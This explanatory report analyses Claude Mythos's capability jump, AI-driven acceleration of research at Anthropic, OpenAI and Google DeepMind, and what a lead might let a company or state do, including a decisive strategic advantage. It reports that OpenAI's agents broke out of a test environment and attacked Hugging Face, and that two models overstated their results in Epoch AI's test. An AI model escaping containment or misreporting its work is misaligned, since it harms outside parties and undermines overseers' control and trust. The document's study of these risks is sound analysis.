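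Anthropic wanted to sell models of this strength once it had better safeguards. It did so in June, releasing a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk requests in fields such as security and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts the relevant blocks for a few trusted partners. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme that qualified security professionals can apply to join.

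### Six months of progress or 8.6

Anthropic measured the jump on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. It took the models that had each set a new company record, split them at one of three dates, and compared the rate of progress before and after. Splitting at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave the smallest increase, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. Splitting at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave the largest, from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The later split gives a larger ratio because the second period covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos.

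Some people say Anthropic made six months of progress in those two months, and others say 8.6. The lower estimate uses scores read off Anthropic's chart, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos. That 8-point gain would have taken six months at the old pace. The higher estimate uses the fitted slope of 67.4 points a year, which gives a gain of about 11 points in two months, or 8.6 months of progress at the old pace.

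Those two gains can't both be right. Eight points in two months is only 48 points a year, so the fitted line must either start about 3 points below Opus 4.6's actual score or cover about six weeks instead of two months. The first is quite possible, because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the actual scores.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos, it published a single trend line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos was 5.8 points above it. The trend rose 2.3 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, so Mythos was about 8 points above the trend's level at the time of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the chart.

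| Method | Gain in two months | Earlier pace | Equivalent past progress | Distance ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores read off the chart | 8 points | 15.7 a year | 6.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Slope fitted after Opus 4.6 | 11.2 points | 15.7 a year | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Distance above the single line | 8.1 points | 13.6 a year | 7.1 months | 5.1 months |

The best estimate is therefore a lead of four or five months over the old trend, but the uncertainty is large. Most of the tests in the index were too easy for Mythos, so few could determine its score precisely. The estimate also depends on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, it would have been only 3.5 points above the trend line.

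These figures compare Mythos only with Anthropic's earlier models. Outsiders who compared it with the whole industry found a much smaller jump. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos, so the outsiders converted Anthropic's numbers to Epoch AI's scale. Todd reports an estimate of about 161, close to the industry's trend. He had heard that even this estimate was slightly too high, because Anthropic had fixed its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

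The two results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.7 was about 4 points below the industry trend at the time, while a score of 161 would be 1 or 2 points above it. Anthropic had jumped from a few months behind the trend to slightly ahead of it.

METR's time horizon also gives little sign of a break in the trend. METR put the 50% horizon of Mythos at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Todd had expected about 40 hours, based on the AECI. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours, which would grow to about 20 in two months if it doubled every four months. The interval leaves room for a large jump, but METR's longest task takes a person only about 30 hours, so its tests provide little evidence about horizons beyond that. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated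 the doubling time from METR's results at 80% success. Adding Mythos shortened it only from 4.2 months to 4.

### A larger jump in computer security

Mythos was further ahead in security, even compared with every company's models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

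A single test can make the jump look far bigger than this. In one, Anthropic asked its models to exploit known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. But when Anthropic turned this into a formal test, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one flaw, and unreliably, while Mythos could exploit four. The test also left out some of the browser's defences.

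A modest gain in skill can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a task with many steps. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps, and failing any step ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about 3% of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 97%, it will complete the attack about 38% of the time.

AISI has a real test of roughly this kind called The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that it later gave to Kimi K3. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* argues that being first did not require a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already come very close to finishing. The result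 also doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

The evidence that Mythos was a jump ahead in finding flaws is weaker, although this skill attracted the most attention. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded in software from 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing had paid for much extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several other AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI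 concludes that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

### What caused the jump

Mythos may simply be a much bigger model. Anthropic priced it at about five times as much as the Opus models, so Todd infers that it could be about five times as large. This is indirect evidence, since a company can also charge more when supply is scarce. But a one-off increase in size should cause a jump, not a faster trend, and the next models fit that prediction. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as evidence that Mythos was above the trend because of its extra size. Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, still did not surpass Mythos Preview.

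After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that specific research advances by its human staff accounted for the gains it could identify, but it will not publish the details. These advances could include the kind of secret insight that Yudkowsky expects to put one project ahead. If so, that insight should also have helped Opus 4.7, unless it came too late for that model or its benefit, like much of the Transformer's advantage, appears only at large scale. Research advances and greater scale could also both explain the gains, because a company may need a new method before it can make good use of a much larger model.

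Chance could account for part of the general score. Mythos is a single result, and a different but reasonable choice of tests would have raised or lowered its score. Anthropic checked for this by recalculating the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time. It wanted to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it came out. Anthropic still describes the error bars as large and does not know whether the faster pace will continue. Chance is a less likely explanation for the security results, because AISI and Anthropic each found large gains on different tests.

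Anthropic's catching up with its rivals explains why Mythos was well above Anthropic's trend but near the industry's. It doesn't explain the security results, where Mythos was well ahead of what any company had released.

Todd also considers whether Mythos had learned general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes. A model with those skills could go from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months without much further training, so progress on long tasks would keep accelerating. Anthropic does attribute the model's security skills to its strength in coding and reasoning over many steps. But if Mythos had suddenly gained general skills for long tasks, METR's time horizon should have risen far above its trend, and there is no clear sign that it did.

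AI-assisted research is the least likely cause of the jump. Any AI help in building Mythos came from earlier models, and Todd estimates that AI speeds up research about 1.2 times even with Mythos. Anthropic investigated early reports that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own, and found that in some cases it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. When outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos did find four of the five key ideas, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, found two. That skill could speed up work on later models, but it can't explain how Mythos itself improved.

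A larger model and new methods from Anthropic's researchers are therefore the most likely causes. Todd leans towards the larger training run or chance. Only Anthropic knows how much each contributed.

### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI matched Mythos on general capability within 16 days. Its GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as outsiders estimated for Mythos.

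The security lead lasted longer, though many people thought at first that OpenAI had matched it too. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos that AISI had tested. When AISI tested a later version, Mythos completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. Epoch AI identifies this later version as the one that Glasswing partners received. Several popular security tests had also become too easy to separate the two models. On Epoch AI's security index, GPT-5.5 was behind Mythos by the equivalent of about four months of past progress.

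By 23 July, some released models did as well as Mythos on The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI counted four closed models on general release that had completed it, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. They do not name the four, and Anthropic may have made some of them, so this does not prove that a rival had caught up.

| Measure | Models that matched Mythos Preview | Time after 7 April |
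|---|---|---|
| General capability on Epoch AI's index, with Mythos's score estimated | GPT-5.5 Pro | 16 days |
| The Last Ones, early version of Mythos (3 of 10) | GPT-5.5 | 16 days |
| The Last Ones, later version (6 of 10) | Closed models from unnamed developers | 15 weeks at most |
| Cooling Tower (3 of 10) | None by early June | More than 8 weeks |
| The Last Ones, open-weight models only | None by late July | More than 15 weeks |

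Anthropic may have stayed ahead in security even after other models reached this level, because in June it had released Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks.

Open-weight models took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short security tasks and Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025. But AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jumps of April. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, though on average it got only about as far as Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 would put it at about the level of the best closed models of March or April,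 so open-weight models may have been approaching Mythos Preview by October.

All these lags start from the announcement of Mythos, which came six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the two companies were.

### Which of the four views it supports

The case mostly supports Christiano's view that progress is fast but continuous. Slightly weaker models came first, as he predicts. Opus 4.6 could already get halfway through the simulated attack, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. OpenAI released a model of similar general ability 16 days later, far too soon to have copied Mythos after the announcement, so the two companies must have been working towards the same level in parallel. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete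 was doubling every 4.7 months, and in April both companies' models went well beyond that trend.

People who expect jumps can point to the seven months in security. This is far too small to count as a jump in AI Impacts' survey, though it fits the survey's finding that single features jump more often than overall performance. The case better supports Yudkowsky's separate point that smooth progress can have sudden effects. Claude Mythos was near the industry's trend in general ability, yet it led its developer to restrict access and some of the world's largest software companies to search their code for flaws.

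Mythos also supports the view that rivals catch up quickly, since OpenAI erased Anthropic's general lead within weeks. But the usual ways of copying contributed little, and Anthropic's restrictions kept most rivals from training on the model's answers. Mythos is therefore better evidence that the leading companies are close in capability than that secrets leak fast. It would have been a harder test of whether rivals catch up quickly if Anthropic had found a method nobody else was close to finding.

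The case provides little evidence so far about whether using AI to do AI research would widen a developer's lead. Opus 4.7 came out less than eight weeks after Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos, which was probably too soon for Mythos to have affected it. If Mythos did speed up Anthropic's research, the gains should appear in the models the company trained afterwards.

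## How much AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies

If Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the company's later models should have improved faster than its earlier ones. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking for such a speed-up and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published figures, but these measure different things and are less dramatic.

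### What METR found at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, though METR did not ask to try them. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

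Anthropic had reasons to want either a large or a small speedup. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15.

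The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on what METR assumes about the difficulty of the test problems, because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest problems are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

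The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models can argue that Mythos was a jump and the pace never changed. METR added the unreleased models, dating each by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7. But an online commenter replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fitted well. If that fit is right, part of the year's gain was a one-off, and the lasting speed-up is closer to 1.6 than 2.

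METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is improving twice as fast, AI alone would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast:

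1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

If the overall figure is really 1.4, the same 80% share gives about 1.3. That is still slightly above Todd's spring estimate of 1.2, and at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had expected for 2026. But the 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

At Anthropic, AI still mostly assists human researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff saw early signs that this might change. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds,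 a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster growth is a weak basis for such a forecast, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of how soon a bottleneck might appear, so outsiders can't check it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose where a redaction mattered. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, key measurements taken during a model's development, and forecasts for future models.

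Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information. This is plausible, because a rival could save a lot of money by learning which methods worked. It also suggests that Anthropic believes it has useful secrets that its rivals haven't found. Having such secrets is one of the conditions for a lasting lead, but outsiders can't tell how valuable Anthropic's are. A company might also redact its failures, since they would show rivals what not to try.

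The redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed its own conflict of interest, which is that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions.

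Anthropic's earlier public account was more reassuring than its private one. In a report published in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

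The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra says Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon, but Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

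### Is Anthropic pulling away?

When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, so benchmark comparisons would understate what its models can do.

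If the first explanation is right, the true speed-up is probably nearer 1.4, and there is less reason to think Anthropic is pulling away. The second would mean that Anthropic may be further ahead in useful work than public scores suggest. But a constant difference in tuning would mainly lower Anthropic's scores without changing how fast they rise, so the second explanation is more plausible if other developers have been tuning their models more closely over time. METR did not choose between the two.

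Both figures compare a current pace with an earlier one, so they don't show how fast Anthropic is moving compared with its rivals. A developer that doubles its pace from 7 points a year to 14 is still slower than one that has steadily gained 15.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's acceleration was mostly the same one OpenAI had gone through earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores show no similar change until late 2025. Each company would then have sped up once, at different times, because of large-scale reinforcement learning. This would explain why the industry as a whole isn't improving four times as fast as before 2024.

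The timing is a problem for the reinforcement learning theory, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its scores began to rise faster. Anthropic may have needed that long to apply the method on a large scale. METR also accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, so reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it. If reinforcement learning was the cause, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after its speed-up. If AI assistance is now the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models get better at research.

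Even on nostalgebraist's interpretation, Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI, because it was already improving slightly faster before either company sped up. This faster improvement has let Anthropic catch up, and it will pull ahead if the difference lasts.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own figures

The most quoted figure in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, is that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that several agents can run at once, so the figure means nearly 25 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day. It doesn't mean three extra days of research, because an agent's hours count the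 same whether its task succeeds or fails.

Other numbers in the report give a better idea of how researchers use agents. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI admits that it also had much more computing power. Agents succeeded more often than at the start of the year, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning.

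OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it doesn't estimate how much faster its models are improving, and it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code or the number of experiments. It promised to keep publishing such data, and published a second report in November.

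The September report includes an accidental test of what limits research. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and in August it tightened security around its Astra models again. In the week after the August change, the computing power used by the Astra experiments in the data fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, which fits the view that computing power, as well as labour, limits progress.

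Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account a few weeks later. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, because improvements get harder to find and a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer models, or applying the term to any use of AI in research. The October report is stronger evidence about the pace of progress because it rests on an index rather than a general remark.

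| Company | What it or METR measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth of capability scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace, or 1.4 with other developers' models included |
| OpenAI | Running time of AI agents, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of its internal capability index, as of October 2026 | No significant speed-up |

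Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's results are the easiest to compare because both are about how an internal index grew. If both are right, the companies are getting very different benefits from similar tools. But the indexes contain different tests, and no outsider has examined Google DeepMind's data the way METR examined Anthropic's.

### Poor inventors, useful assistants

For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested in October whether models could make a research advance by themselves. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew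 about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

These failures are compatible with METR's result because METR measured people and AI working together. Suppose a researcher spends two days choosing an idea and interpreting the results, and eight days writing code, running experiments and fixing errors. If AI cuts the eight days to two, the project takes four days instead of ten, even if AI contributes no ideas. The same AI working alone might choose a bad idea and achieve nothing. Models also improve through better data and many small fixes, which don't require inventing a new method.

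Cotra estimates that researchers at Anthropic would have to work about ten times as fast for AI to double overall progress, because experiments also need computing power and new ideas get harder to find. In the example, they could never work more than five times as fast, because AI can't shorten two of the ten days, however good it is. So if Cotra is right, this explanation is incomplete, and AI must also be reducing the time people spend choosing and judging ideas.

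Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up research indirectly, by making experiments easier to set up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. A team that can quickly test twenty ideas has less need to guess which two are best. This works only if the company has enough chips to run the tests, so it should help the richest developers most.

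Epoch AI also tested publicly available models, while Anthropic's staff have stronger ones. Models are still improving. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Why staff surveys mislead

Anthropic's staff have reported increasing gains from AI. *wunan's Shortform* reports that the median heavy user of Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to be twice as productive as normal. The figure for Mythos Preview was about four times. In October 2026, staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is close to her own estimate of ten times, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The three figures come from different questions and different groups of people, so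 they don't form a reliable trend.

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own software projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks had taken them 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

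That experiment used AI tools from early 2025, and repeating it has become difficult. In a February update on its follow-up experiment, METR (2026) reported that between 30% and 50% of the developers were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks its new estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low. Surveys may have the opposite problem and overstate the benefit.

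AI can also speed up workers more than it raises the value of their work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but might not have bothered to make it without AI.

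Small samples and careless counting add to the problem. In its May review of an Anthropic survey, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research suggests that a third party should survey or interview staff instead, and that Anthropic should state its own view of the speed-up precisely. Better surveys could help show where researchers save time, but not how fast a company's models are improving.

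### How to measure whether a lead is growing

The most direct way to see whether one developer is pulling away is to run the same private tests on several developers' best internal models. An evaluator would record when each company's staff first had a model at a given level, then calculate how many months each rival was behind the leader. If the lag grew from three months to five and then eight at successively higher levels, the leader would be pulling away. A widening gap in scores would not be enough evidence, because if every developer speeds up, the gap can widen even when the lag in months stays the same.

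METR did part of this at Anthropic, using the dates when staff got access to models. Nobody has published the same data for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but they were testing how it monitors its agents.

Even this measurement would come late, because faster growth in capability becomes visible only after a company has built the improved model, according to a July note by METR (2026). Tracking how much computing power each company needs to reach a fixed level of performance could give an earlier warning. Suppose two developers start level, and the first halves the computing power it needs every four months, while the second halves it every eight. After a year, the first needs an eighth as much as before and the second a little over a third, so the first can get almost three times as much from the same chips. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's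 progress in algorithms, but Anthropic redacted them along with other details.

Released models do not yet show Anthropic pulling away. Anthropic had been improving at the faster pace for about a year by late October 2026, but OpenAI's best released model still scored about 3 points higher than Anthropic's on Epoch AI's general index. Anthropic's unreleased models could still be ahead, but OpenAI has unreleased models too.

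## What a lead would let a company or a country do

A lead of a few months could be worth billions of dollars to a company and still be far too short to defeat a foreign government. The ordinary benefits of a lead are commercial (customers and revenue) and strategic (better intelligence and weapons). The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world.

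### Customers and revenue

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business use in 2026. Ramp, a corporate card issuer, tracks the share of its American business customers that pay each AI developer. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* covers January, its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* covers April, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) covers October.

| Month | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI |
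|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Revenue changed even more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's securities filing, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same period, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue therefore went from about 40% of OpenAI's to 170%. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so these ratios are rough, but accounting is unlikely to explain a fourfold change.

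A better general model doesn't explain it either. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, by 144%. For most of that quarter, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on sale, and Anthropic was keeping Claude Mythos Preview from ordinary customers. Anthropic's strength was in programming, and engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. A lead in one skill that customers wanted was apparently worth more than a lead on the general index.

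The surge didn't last. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's by nearly 50%. OpenAI had recovered with new models, lower prices and better agents. Customers can switch suppliers easily, and many use more than one. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of the businesses using either company used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.

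Some evidence suggests that customers are more loyal than this. a16z's *State of AI*, from an investment firm with stakes in AI companies, reports that people who switch to a model for a really new capability do not switch back. However, *The AI Colander* (2026), an investor's blog post, estimates that even the models that retain customers best keep only about 40% of them after five months, compared with 90% for ordinary business software. But that estimate counts a customer who moves from one Claude model to the next as lost to the old model, so companies probably keep more customers than their individual models do.

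Competition also limits what a leader can charge. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price businesses paid for AI output fell by 41% between March and September. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue growth between the second and third quarters, or a tenth of what it would otherwise have gained.

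A commercial lead matters strategically because it pays for chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. About half of that is due before the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), yet the company had made an operating profit in only one of its last seven quarters. Those commitments could extend its lead if revenue keeps growing, or ruin the company if a rival takes its customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't expect its present lead to protect it, even though it has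 the highest revenue.

### Intelligence and military power

Hacking is probably the quickest way for a government to use a better model. Suppose only one country had a model with the security skills of Mythos, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its intelligence agencies could find unknown flaws in a rival's systems and install backdoors. Some backdoors would remain after the rival had an equally good model, so a short lead could have lasting effects. But the advantage would shrink each time the rival fixed a flaw, and companies with access to Mythos spent months fixing theirs.

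Other military benefits take longer. A better model can help analysts read intercepted messages within days, but it will not give a navy new submarines within six months. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), also covers AI's effects on the resources behind national power and on how well governments understand events. These effects matter a lot over a decade but much less over seven months, which is about how far Chinese models have trailed American ones.

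The follower still has useful models, even if they are slightly weaker. A source who talks to factions in the US administration told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI was "already deeply integrated into both countries' intelligence and military". A lead of several months therefore gives one side better tools, but the other side still has good ones.

### Bostrom's argument about timing

Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superintelligence would be alone at that point. He argues that this depends on how far apart the leading projects are and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the second project begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

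To judge how far apart projects are likely to be, he drew up a table of past races for strategically important technologies, including nuclear weapons and satellites. The second country was usually a few months to a few years behind. These are the dates for some races of this kind:

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
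| Hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

The length of each gap depends on what counts as matching the leader. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a comparable design until November 1955, so by that standard the gap was three years. The same problem arises with AI models, since OpenAI matched Mythos much sooner in general ability than in security.

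The leading American AI companies are weeks or months apart. By Bostrom's argument, one of them would go through the change alone only if the change were about as short as that gap. This is why people who worry about a decisive lead care so much about the speed of AI research. Grace thought a takeover was possible without a sudden jump, but less likely.

### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, but it did not dominate the world in that time. The Soviet Union meanwhile tightened its control of eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. It also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

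One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, only about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe. Many Americans also thought that an unprovoked attack would be wrong, and few wanted another war so soon.

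American officials didn't know how long their lead would last, either. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

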